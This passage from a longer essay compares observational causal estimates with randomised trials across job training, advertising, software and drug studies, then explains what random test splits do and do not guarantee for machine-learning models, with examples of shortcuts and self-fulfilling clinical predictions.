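A man who earned $19,000 in 1975 will probably earn more in 1978 than one who earned $3,000, whether or not the second man trains. LaLonde tried the adjustments economists used at the time, such as regressions on age, schooling and race, or comparisons of how much each man's earnings had changed. With the trial's own comparison group, all seven of his regression methods gave an estimate of about $886. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, which would mean that training had lowered men's earnings. Their modest standard errors made them look trustworthy, and tests of how well each model fitted the data did not identify the ones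 near $886. A more elaborate method that also modelled who joined the programme came somewhat closer, but still left what LaLonde called a "considerable range of imprecise estimates".

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. They kept only the men in LaLonde's trial data whose 1974 earnings were on record, 185 who trained and 260 who did not. For these men, the trial's estimate of the effect of training on earnings was $1,794. A second year of earnings before training helps to distinguish men who were always poor from men who had just lost a good job. Dehejia and Wahba estimated each man's propensity score, dropped the survey men who resembled none of the participants, and got estimates close to the trial's.

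Discarding most of the survey men increases the standard error less than one might expect, because the small number of trained men limits precision in both cases. The standard error of a simple comparison is proportional to √(1/185 + 1/15,922) when the 185 trained men are compared with the whole Current Population Survey group, and to √(1/185 + 1/185) when each is matched to one survey man. Matching uses about 1% of the survey men, but its standard error is only about 40% larger.

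Imbens and Xu applied nine methods of adjustment to Dehejia and Wahba's data, from plain regression to doubly robust estimation with machine learning. Before adjustment, the trained men earned $8,497 less on average than men in the Current Population Survey. All nine adjusted estimates were positive, and several were close to the trial's estimate of $1,794. When Imbens and Xu cut the data to 164 trained men and 164 similar survey men, the estimates moved closer together, around the trial's figure for those men, $1,911.

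Results from the other survey were less reassuring. The raw gap was −$15,204, and the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After the same trimming, which left 80 men in each group, the adjusted estimates were all negative, while the trial's estimate was $306. With so few men, chance could explain that difference. In LaLonde's original sample, which has no 1974 earnings, most modern methods also agreed fairly well with each other, and most of their estimates were negative.

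Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test on 1975 earnings, which the later training cannot have changed. With the trial's comparison group, the estimated effect was near zero. With a comparison group from either survey, every method gave a large negative effect, even after trimming. The test required leaving 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so it may have failed only because those earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis does adjust for. It may also have failed because something unrecorded, such as perseverance, influenced both who trained and what they earned. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does not support unconfoundedness.

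The apparent success with the Current Population Survey also looks weaker for particular kinds of men. Before trimming, the doubly robust estimate matched the trial's average, but the estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial. The errors for different kinds of men had cancelled out in the average. Imbens and Xu think results like these may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". Nine methods that use the same ten characteristics will tend to agree, and they will all tend to be wrong if another characteristic matters.

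### Advertisements and a Windows feature

LaLonde's surveys recorded only a few characteristics of each man. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether more detailed data would bring adjusted estimates closer to trial results, using 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, where Moakler worked. The median experiment had 7.3 million users and ran for 30 days.

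Each experiment had a test group who could see the advertisement and a control group who could not. Only about 77% of the test group saw it. To imitate an advertiser with no control group, the researchers compared test-group users who saw the advertisement with those who did not, and adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user. These included age, recent purchases and Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond.

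Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement raises the number of people who act. If 105 of the people who saw it bought the product and 100 of them would have bought it anyway, the lift is 5%. The table gives the median lift across experiments.

| Outcome | Randomised experiments | Machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
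| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In every row, even the better method's error is larger than the effect itself. An advertiser who relied on that method would typically believe that an advertisement sold nearly five times as many extra products as it did.

Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook auctions each advertising space automatically, and its estimate of how likely the user is to respond helps decide the winner. People who see an advertisement are therefore often people who would have bought the product anyway. Correcting for this selection would require a record of the data available to Facebook's systems at each auction, which the company does not keep because billions of auctions take place every day. Adjustment worked somewhat better in campaigns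 that sought new customers than in those aimed at people who already knew the advertiser. It also worked better when more of the test group had not seen the advertisement, which left more people to compare with.

Microsoft made a cleaner comparison possible by releasing a Windows feature in two ways at once. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026), who both work at Microsoft, used one sample of about 435,000 computers in which the company switched the feature on at random, and another of about 445,000 in which 4.5% of the owners had switched it on themselves. The two samples were otherwise very similar, unlike LaLonde's. The owners who switched the feature on themselves were heavier users, with 54 hours of use in two weeks against 38 for everyone else.

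For a general measure of the computers' performance, the confidence intervals of all five adjustment methods contained the trial's answer, but only after Young and Dillon had dropped the 32% of computers whose owners were almost certain to opt in or almost certain not to, tuned their machine-learning models to the data and averaged over many runs. With less careful models, the doubly robust estimates moved away from the trial's answer, and the worst were no better than the raw comparison. Models that predicted the outcome and the choice to opt in more accurately nearly always gave better estimates of the effect, which is useful because an analyst can measure predictive accuracy without a trial.

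The same careful adjustment failed on the outcome that the feature was meant to change. The best estimates put the fall in its probability at 54%, compared with 43% in the trial, and barely differed from the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. The recorded characteristics hardly predicted this outcome among the volunteers (AUC 0.54), so adjusting for them could do little to correct the estimate. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature and the outcome are, so outsiders cannot guess what is missing. The two groups may also have received slightly different treatments, because some volunteers had probably had the feature for months, while people in the trial had it for two weeks.

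A sensitivity analysis made the correct estimate, for general performance, look fragile and the wrong one, for the feature's target, look robust. To reduce the estimated effect on general performance to zero, a hidden confounder would have had to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the decision to opt in. For the target, the figure was 75%, because the feature's effect was so large that no plausible confounder could have eliminated it. But the analysis tests only whether confounding could reduce an effect to zero, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the fall is 43% or 54%, for instance because the feature costs money.

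Young and Dillon also divided the computers into groups by how strongly the feature affected them in the trial. The observational estimates were too large for every group, but they put the groups in the same order as the trial did. A company that only wanted to know where the feature would matter most could have used that ranking.

### Thirty-two drug trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, by Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration that emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers identified new users of the drugs, matched them by propensity score on more than 100 characteristics, and publicly registered the plan before looking at any outcomes. They deliberately chose trials that claims data could plausibly emulate, so the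 results show what this approach can do under good conditions.

Across the pairs, the correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step. It was 0.93 in the 16 pairs where the databases could closely copy the trial's design, and 0.53 in the other 16. According to the project's 2023 report, the researchers chose this split after the fact, the confidence interval for the second group's correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.83, and removing one or two unusual pairs can lower the overall correlation to 0.44 or raise it to 0.86. A high correlation also does not guarantee accuracy, because a method that exaggerated every drug's effect by the same factor would still have a correlation of 1.

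Individual pairs are more informative. The figures below are hazard ratios or, for some trials, a similar ratio. A value under 1 favours the drug under test.

| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA-REG | Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
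| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

For EMPA-REG, the unadjusted estimate from patient records exaggerated the drug's benefit, presumably because healthier patients were more likely to get it, and adjustment removed nearly all of the excess. For HORIZON-PFT, adjustment turned apparent harm into a clear benefit, though a smaller one than the trial found. That drug's benefit builds up slowly, and patients in the databases stayed on it for much less time than those in the trial.

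When researchers tried to reproduce the SAVOR-TIMI trial with insurance records, adjustment removed only half of the ordinary confounding. The trial compared a diabetes drug with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the researchers used a comparison group of people who started a drug that should have no effect on the heart. That drug belonged to an older, much cheaper class. People who got the newer drug were probably better off, and claims data contain little information about income.

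PARADIGM-HF is the most awkward case, because adjustment moved the estimate further from the trial's. Residual confounding or a difference in the question could explain this. Everyone in the trial first completed a preliminary period on medication and had to stop earlier treatment when the study began, and insurance records cannot reproduce either step. The lung trials have the same problem. Patients who abruptly stop their usual inhaler may have more flare-ups, so a trial that makes them stop may partly measure the effect of stopping. In such a case, both estimates could be correct but answer different questions. Wang and Schneeweiss admit that they cannot separate bias, chance and differences in design.

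The team also ran 35 placebo tests or similar checks on outcomes for which they knew what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. In five of the six that failed, the database still agreed closely with the trial on the main outcome. A failed check is a good reason to doubt a result, but it does not prove the result wrong.

### Heart failure in British records

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, set a harder test by studying treatments that doctors prescribe according to how ill a patient is. They used British general-practice records, linked to hospital admissions and deaths, for people whose hearts pump weakly. Randomised trials had shown that beta-blockers reduce deaths among these patients and that digoxin does not affect their survival. If adjustment worked, it should have reproduced both findings.

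Following the TARGET guideline, the researchers set up an imaginary trial for each month from 2010 to 2015, comparing people who started the drug that month with people who did not. Three standard methods adjusted for 39 characteristics. The fourth used a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which took each patient's whole medical history as input and learned what to adjust for. The ratios below compare deaths over two years. A ratio above 1 means more deaths with the drug.

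| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| No adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Propensity score matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Propensity score weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Doubly robust | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Transformer | 1.16 | 1.44 |

No method found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all of them made digoxin appear to increase mortality. The Transformer did no better than simple matching, but Fan and colleagues warn against ranking the methods because each gives an estimate for a slightly different set of patients.

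The reason is probably that the records lacked important information. Doctors grade heart failure by how much activity a patient can manage before becoming breathless, and that grade was missing for more than 95% of patients. Heart rate was missing for more than half. Adjustment could account for an irregular heartbeat, which 87% of patients who started digoxin had, compared with 34% of the others, but not for a doctor's impression that a patient was getting worse. The researchers hoped that other entries in the records would stand in for severity, but those entries were evidently not good enough substitutes.

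This would have been easy to miss in a simulation. The team kept the real patients but simulated who took the drug and who died, using formulas in which five recorded illnesses were the confounders. The true effect was a ratio of 0.61, and the unadjusted estimate was 1.20. Every method came close to the truth, with estimates from 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers left two of the five illnesses out of the adjustment, the estimate rose to 0.78 with weighting and 0.75 with the doubly robust method. The Transformer still gave 0.64, because the illnesses were in the histories it read. A developer who had tested it only in simulation would have had good reason to trust it, but the simulation could not show how it would perform with unrecorded confounders, because all of the simulated confounders were in the records.

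### The case for observational evidence

Defenders of observational evidence can cite one of its well-known failures. Observational studies seemed to show that hormone therapy after the menopause protected the heart, but a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found more heart disease among women on combined hormones than among women on a placebo. The harm also appeared in the observational data once researchers compared women starting the therapy with women not starting it, although confounding had been an obvious possible explanation for the disagreement, since women who chose the therapy may have been healthier and wealthier.

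An invented example shows how the original comparison could go so wrong without any confounding. Suppose 1,000 women start the therapy, 1,000 similar women do not, and 100 in each group have vulnerable arteries. In the first year, the therapy causes heart attacks in 50 of its 100 vulnerable women, while 10 of the other 100 have one anyway. After that the therapy has no effect, and each year a tenth of the remaining vulnerable women have a heart attack. In the second year, 5 of the 950 women still on the therapy and 9 of the 990 others have heart attacks. A study that enrols women at the start of the second year would therefore find a 42% lower risk among those on the therapy, even though the therapy group had 55 heart attacks over the two years and the other group had 19.

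The overall record also supports adjusted estimates. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs, each made up of a trial, usually of a drug, and an observational study designed to copy it. Dividing each observational ratio by the trial's ratio gave an average of 0.97, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the observational studies did not consistently find more or less benefit than the trials. In 79% of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance allows. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs that copied the trial closely. One of the studies used a Swedish registry to examine when to start kidney dialysis and found mortality ratios of 0.96 and 0.97, in line with the trial, while a conventional analysis of the same question, with the usual timing errors, gave a result in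 the opposite direction.

Trials also disagree with each other. Two trials of the same blood thinner had almost the same design, but one enrolled patients with clots in the leg and the other patients with clots in the lung. The hazard ratio was 0.68 in the leg trial and 1.12 in the lung trial. The insurance records in RCT-DUPLICATE gave 0.75 and 0.67 respectively. The lung comparison counts as a failure of the database, but the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.68, and nobody knows whether the trial or the records came nearer the truth. If two good trials can differ this much, it is unreasonable to expect records to match each one.

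Researchers who know a trial's result can steer their analysis towards it, even without meaning to. To guard against this, Wang and Schneeweiss registered two of their database studies while the trials were still running. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, they estimated 0.91 and the trial later reported 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer trial, they estimated 1.35 and the trial reported 1.28. Both count as successes, but the second is a weak one because the trial was so small that its result was compatible with anything from 0.59 to 2.79.

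Two predictions are too few to settle the matter, and the remaining evidence tends to point the other way. All the emulations in the 106 pairs came after the trial they copied, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Teams whose results differed from the trial's may have been slower to publish. The same review describes earlier work on routine health records that included only observational studies published before the trial. In those 16 comparisons, the observational studies markedly overestimated the mortality benefit. They did not copy a specified trial, so poor design may explain some of the difference. Fan and colleagues cite a well-known emulation about heart attacks in older patients that a later trial did not confirm.

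Individual estimates can be unreliable even when their errors average out. The 0.97 average includes ratios that were about a quarter too low for blood clots and a fifth too high for breathing problems. In RCT-DUPLICATE the average error was also close to zero, but 95% of individual errors should fall between about a third too low and nearly half too high. If a trial would give a hazard ratio of 0.85, a good benefit for a modern heart drug, the records could plausibly give anything from 0.58 to 1.26. Some of that spread comes from chance in the trials.

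The most practical argument for adjusted estimates is that the alternative is often no evidence at all. Nobody is likely to pay for a trial that combines two companies' drugs, and trials often leave out very old patients. In these cases, the right comparison is between an adjusted estimate and a doctor's guess.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The choice of statistical method explains little about whether adjusted estimates match trials. In most of these studies, sophisticated methods succeeded and failed in the same cases as simple ones. Young and Dillon's general measure is the main exception, though even there the simplest regression did well once they had trimmed the sample. Adjustment did somewhat better in Facebook's larger experiments, but even billions of observations did not remove the bias.

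The match depended mostly on whether the records contained the reasons for the choice. Adding more features helps only if they include those reasons. The best evidence is Microsoft's two outcomes, which were studied with the same computers, volunteers and methods. Heavier users were more likely to opt in, and usage was the strongest recorded confounder for general performance, so adjusting for it helped correct that estimate. No recorded variable explained much of the variation in the targeted outcome. Facebook's data did not include the inputs to its auction, and British doctors did not record how breathless their patients were.

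Unrecorded reasons for treatment matter less when a study compares two drugs for the same condition, since both groups needed treatment. Fan and colleagues compared people who started a drug with people who did not, so any reason for treating could confound the comparison, which they list as a limitation. RCT-DUPLICATE mostly compared two drugs. Where it had to use a stand-in for a placebo, a poor choice visibly distorted the estimate, as in its emulation of SAVOR-TIMI.

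To match a trial, an observational study also has to address the same question in similar people. Wang and colleagues found that emulations matched less well when a drug's effect took a long time to appear. The match also tended to be worse when the records captured the outcome poorly or covered a different mix of patients, though the evidence for these was weaker. Two of their studies used records from American military veterans, 98.8% of whom were men, to copy a trial in which 66% were men, and both estimates differed from the trial's result by more than chance would explain.

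The larger the true effect, the more bias an estimate can have and still show the right direction. Microsoft's estimate for the targeted outcome was off by about a quarter of the true effect, but it correctly showed that the feature lowered that outcome. A bias of the same absolute size would have been much larger than a 5% increase in sales or a 15% reduction in heart attacks, and most treatments still in dispute have effects closer to those.

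An analyst who has only records can look for these features beforehand, but they are a rough guide. Wang and colleagues combined the best predictors of agreement in one model, which explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the emulations matched their trials.

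## What a random split guarantees

Most machine-learning projects don't estimate the effect of a treatment, so they have no trial to compare themselves with. They use chance only when researchers shuffle the dataset and put perhaps 80% of the records into a training set and the rest into a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

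A random split uses chance only to decide whether each record goes into the training set or the test set. Unlike random assignment in a trial, where chance decides who gets the drug, it does not prevent severity from influencing treatment. Every patient already has a diagnosis, a hospital and a treatment before the split, so any link between them in the full dataset will appear in both sets.

If an analyst in the drug example splits the hospital's 1,000 records in half at random, each half will contain about 250 treated patients, of whom about 29% died, and about 250 untreated patients, of whom about 16% died. In both halves, the drug will seem to kill 13 patients in every hundred. This agreement shows that the 13-point gap is stable across the hospital's records, but doctors still chose which patients got the drug in both halves.

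### The margin of error

What the split does guarantee is an honest measurement of accuracy on the source the records came from. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on an unlimited supply of such records, and p̂ its accuracy on n test records. If the test records are independent of each other, and the researchers settled on the classifier before using them, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

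Setting the right-hand side to δ, the risk of error one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the margin

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test records and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136. At least 95% of the time, the measured accuracy will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on the same source. With 1,000 records the margin is 4.3 points. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound this way for a neural network, without assuming anything about how the network works. Like the theorem behind randomised trials, the bound requires few assumptions. It is also conservative, since the usual standard-error calculation for a classifier that is right 90% of the time gives a margin of only 0.6 points with 10,000 records.

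Both conditions can fail. If a team tests 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 records and reports the best one, the margin must cover all 1,000 and grows to 2.3 points. If the team designs each new model after seeing the last one's test score, even that calculation no longer applies. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, report that researchers reuse test data far more than the bounds allow, yet replications suggest that popular benchmarks have held up. They argue that many models make similar predictions, which limits the harm from reuse.

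Records are not independent when one person supplies many of them. Suppose the 10,000 test scans come from 100 patients, and the classifier is either right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the margin is 13.6 points. If the same patients also appear in the training set, the model may do well by recognising individuals. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that a test of this kind can give stable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Cross-validation repeats the split so that every record takes a turn in the test set, but the training sets overlap, so Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, cautions against treating the rounds as independent experiments.

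### Two hospitals

Even when both conditions hold, the margin applies only to the source of the data. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of scans from diseased and healthy people. Hospital A, which specialises in the disease, supplied 90% of the diseased scans and 10% of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. Hospital A's scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. The disease also has a visible sign, which gives the right answer 80% of the time at either hospital. A test set of 10,000 scans would look like this on average:

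| Scan | Diseased | Healthy | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's mark, sign present | 3,600 | 100 | Diseased |
| Hospital A's mark, sign absent | 900 | 400 | Diseased |
| No mark, sign present | 400 | 900 | Healthy |
| No mark, sign absent | 100 | 3,600 | Healthy |

A classifier that relies on the sign gets 8,000 scans right, or 80%. The best guess in every row follows the mark, whatever the sign, so the most accurate rule is "diseased if the mark is there". That rule gets 9,000 scans right. It disagrees with the sign on 2,600 scans and is right on 1,800 of them. Because training selects for accuracy, it will tend to produce this rule, and the random split will correctly measure its accuracy as about 90%.

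A third hospital buys the software. All its scans come from one machine, so the mark is either on every image or on none. The rule therefore gives every patient the same answer, and is right half the time if half of them have the disease. The visible sign would still have been right for 80% of them. At a hospital where the mark went with healthy patients nine times in ten, the rule would score 10%. The measured 90% is compatible with all these results, because the bound does not cover accuracy on any other source.

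A model that reports probabilities would lose less. At a hospital where every scan carries the mark, it would estimate a 97% chance of disease for patients with the sign and a 69% chance for those without it. It would still rank diseased patients above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, down from 0.95 on the original test set. But a doctor who treated any figure above 50% as a diagnosis would conclude that every patient had the disease.

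Real files can contain such marks without anyone noticing. One classifier in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) used only file properties, such as image size and compression, to diagnose pneumonia in children. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.992 in cross-validation and 0.496 on the dataset's separate official test set.

### More scans from the same hospitals

A larger dataset from hospitals A and B would make the problem worse. A learner chooses between the mark and the sign based on which is right more often on the training scans where they disagree. With only five such scans, the sign will be right more often by luck about one time in six, but with a hundred this will practically never happen. The extra scans help the learner find the best rule for this source, which is the mark. They also narrow the margin of error around 90%, much as more hospital records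 narrowed the interval around the drug's 13 points of apparent harm.

A larger model would be trained on the same 10,000 scans with the same reward. It might pick up a fainter trace of hospital A that a smaller model missed, and rely on the hospital even more. It would stop relying on the hospital only if it learned a sign of the disease that was right more than 90% of the time, because the mark would then no longer be the better predictor. Either change could raise the test score, so the score would not distinguish between them.

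Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain that more data from the same sources does not correct a systematic bias. Their example is a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from scans of people who had to meet criteria such as being a smoker and not having had pneumonia recently. A winning model could score well on held-out scans and still mistake another lung disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital. They add that a second, independently collected dataset is a useful check but may have the same bias. If very ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be missing from both datasets.

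### A trial protocol and a downloaded dataset

Whether a test score will carry over depends on how the records got their labels, and a random split provides no information about that. Researchers running a trial have to document such details in its protocol. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) observe in *Fairness and machine learning* that people do not collect machine-learning datasets to test a specific hypothesis, so often nobody had a reason to record these details.

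| | Trial protocol | Typical downloaded dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who sorted cases into groups? | Chance | Patients, doctors and the institutions that supplied the records |
| Does anyone know the rule? | Yes, the researchers wrote it down in advance | Often only in part |
| Did both groups get the same measurements? | Yes, by design | Perhaps not, if diseased and healthy cases come from different places |
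| Were the people who judged the outcomes blinded? | Often, and the report should say so | Labellers may have known the hospital or read the patient's notes |
| Did anyone log the exclusions? | Yes, with a count at each stage | Often only the final records survive |

A trial compares treated people with untreated people, while the scan dataset compares diseased people with healthy ones. Nobody can assign a disease by chance, so the first row will always differ. The third row matters more for the scans. If each hospital had supplied half of the diseased scans and half of the healthy ones, the mark would not help predict disease, and the best rule would use the sign. The test score would fall from 90% to 80%, and the software would also score 80% at the third hospital.

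Labels can contain the shortcut too. If the radiologists knew that hospital A was the specialist centre, they might have labelled doubtful cases from there as diseased. The test labels would then contain the same kind of mistakes as the training labels, so a model that copied those mistakes would score higher on the test.

Unrecorded exclusions usually make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. Suppose one scan in ten is ambiguous, and the classifier is right on half of those and on 95% of the others. If someone removed the ambiguous scans before releasing the data, the test accuracy would be 95%, but the accuracy in a clinic that sees every patient would be 90.5%.

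In *Causality in machine learning*, Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues attribute the neglect of such questions to habit. They write that most of machine learning takes the training data as given and generally lacks the vocabulary to distinguish observational from randomised data.

### When prediction is enough

Many practitioners would say they don't need a trial's protections because they only want to predict. Dockès and colleagues take this view, quoting the statement in Hernán and Robins's textbook that "no adjustment for confounding is necessary" for a purely predictive goal. For example, a high temperature helps a doctor diagnose an illness whether it causes the illness or results from it.

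Removing a confounder can even make predictions worse. Dockès and colleagues predicted which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers, training on 90,000 people and testing on 9,000. When they removed the influence of age from the data before training, the predictions became worse in every comparison, including those where the test group was older or younger than the training group. In the scan example, a company sorting the two hospitals' archives into probable cases and non-cases should use the mark, because ignoring it would add 1,000 errors per 10,000 scans.

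The defence is sound as long as the model is used under conditions like those that produced the data, but this condition is stricter than it seems. The 90% rule does not help even Hospital A, because it labels every patient there as diseased. The hospital's doctors want to know which patients are ill, and accuracy across both hospitals does not measure that.

A model may also have to make predictions before some of the measurements it was trained on are available. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Causal thinking for decision making on EHR*, trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients with sepsis, using measurements from their first 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.80 on patients not used in training, but fell to 0.75 when it was given only the measurements available before doctors decided on treatment. A model trained on those earlier measurements reached 0.79, so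 most of the loss came from training on information that would arrive too late to inform the decision.

### Deciding with a biased estimate

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, defend using confounded data even to decide whom to treat. Such a decision often depends only on whether an effect exceeds some threshold. Suppose an advertisement is worth showing to a person if it raises their chance of visiting a website by at least 2 percentage points. If it raises someone's chance by 3 points, an estimate of 9 is badly wrong but leads to the right decision.

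They compare a model trained on a large confounded dataset with one trained on a small experiment. Let m be the distance from the true effect to the threshold, b the distance by which confounding pushes the estimate towards the threshold, and γ the variance of the confounded model's estimates divided by that of the experimental model's. If the experimental model is unbiased and the errors are roughly normal, the confounded model makes fewer wrong decisions when

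b/m < 1 − √γ.

In the advertising case, m is 1. If confounding lowers the estimate by half a point on average, b/m is 0.5, and the confounded model is better if its variance is less than a quarter of the other model's, which takes roughly four times as much data. If confounding raises the estimate, b is negative, and the confounded model is better with the same amount of data. If b is greater than m, the typical estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, and more confounded data can't make the confounded model better than the other.

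To test the idea on real records, Fernández-Loría and Provost took nearly 14 million users from a randomised experiment by the advertising company Criteo. They created confounding by deleting treated users who were unlikely to visit the site and untreated users who were likely to, then hid the variable they had used to choose whom to delete. The advertisement's true effect was 1.03 percentage points, but a raw comparison of the remaining treated and untreated users gave 4.08. A model trained on the confounded records still chose better targets than one trained on an experiment with 50,000 users, except when the advertiser wanted to reach only a small fraction of people. The model trained on the experiment estimated the average effect better.

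This result fits Microsoft's experience, where biased estimates put groups of computers in the right order. But it depends on the direction of the bias. In 7,700 simulated datasets, when confounding cancelled out the average effect and both models had the same number of records, the confounded model did as well as the experimental one in only 1.2% of cases. Fernández-Loría and Provost offer checks for cases where no experiment exists, but say passing them does not guarantee a correct ranking. They could tell that the confounded model was better for Criteo because they had 50,000 randomly assigned users to evaluate it on.

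The argument fails in the drug example. The drug lowers the risk of death by 5 points, so m is 5 with a threshold of zero, but the doctors' choices push the estimate 18 points the wrong way. An automated system trained on the unadjusted records would withhold a useful drug from everyone.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A weather forecast does not change the weather, so taking an umbrella cannot make the forecast wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast this with a phone company that predicts which customers will leave and offers them a discount. If those customers stay, the company cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the discount worked. Medical predictions are usually like the phone company's, and the best-known warning is the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

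In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe where that model came from. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a weight. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

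The pattern held in the records because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of them died under that care and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% will look accurate on the test set, because the asthma patients there also had intensive care. If a hospital then uses the prediction to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 will die instead of 50. The test set could not have revealed this danger, since hardly any asthma patients had stayed at home. Collecting the missing records would mean withholding care from people known to need it, which Caruana (2017) calls unethical.

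The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care and so have appeared to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the same false pattern about asthma, but anyone could find that weight and change it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect that more aggressive care explains all three results. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under the care that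 patients actually receive.

Newer models carry the same risk. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to decide whether to offer statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the study, so a patient may appear to be low-risk because similar patients later took the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on ECMO, the machine that oxygenates the blood. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

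Checking a model's accuracy after hospitals adopt it would have exposed the asthma error, but only after the deaths. Sometimes the check would reveal no problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its dying patients, then decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model predicts survival from tumour growth rate, so the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who are the ones radiotherapy helps.

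In a hypothetical example, the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Once the centre follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of every 100 of them die within six months. The model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened from 10 to 30 percentage points. Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, those patients stop dying at the predicted rate and the model seems to get worse.

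Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to predict each patient's risk under every treatment the doctor is considering, for instance with and without statins. In a randomised trial, ordinary predictive methods are enough, because patients were assigned to treatments at random. With any other data, developers have to adjust for the reasons patients received each treatment, and testing on a random split cannot show whether the adjustment worked.

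## How confounders get into public datasets

The scanner mark in the two-hospital example was invented, but real datasets acquire shortcuts in much the same way. Somebody decided which people to record, on which machine and in what file format, and that decision was related to the label. The routes by which confounders enter a dataset differ in who made the decision and when.

| Route | How a misleading link arises |
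|---|---|
| Site and equipment | Sicker patients go to particular hospitals, wards and machines |
| Classes from different sources | One collection supplies the diseased cases and another the healthy ones |
| Processing before release | Software alters the records in a way that makes a later task easier |
| People who write the examples | Writers have habits that differ from one label to the next |
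| Pooling | Each small collection has its own setting and its own tasks |
| Who is recorded | People's health and circumstances affect whether they take part |
| Mining | Researchers search a finished survey for links and publish those they find |

### Site and equipment

Hospitals do not assign patients to X-ray machines at random. For example, someone who has just fallen goes to the emergency department, where a doctor marks the order as urgent and a particular machine takes the image. Each model of machine leaves its own traces in the image, so the image contains information about how urgent the doctor considered the case.

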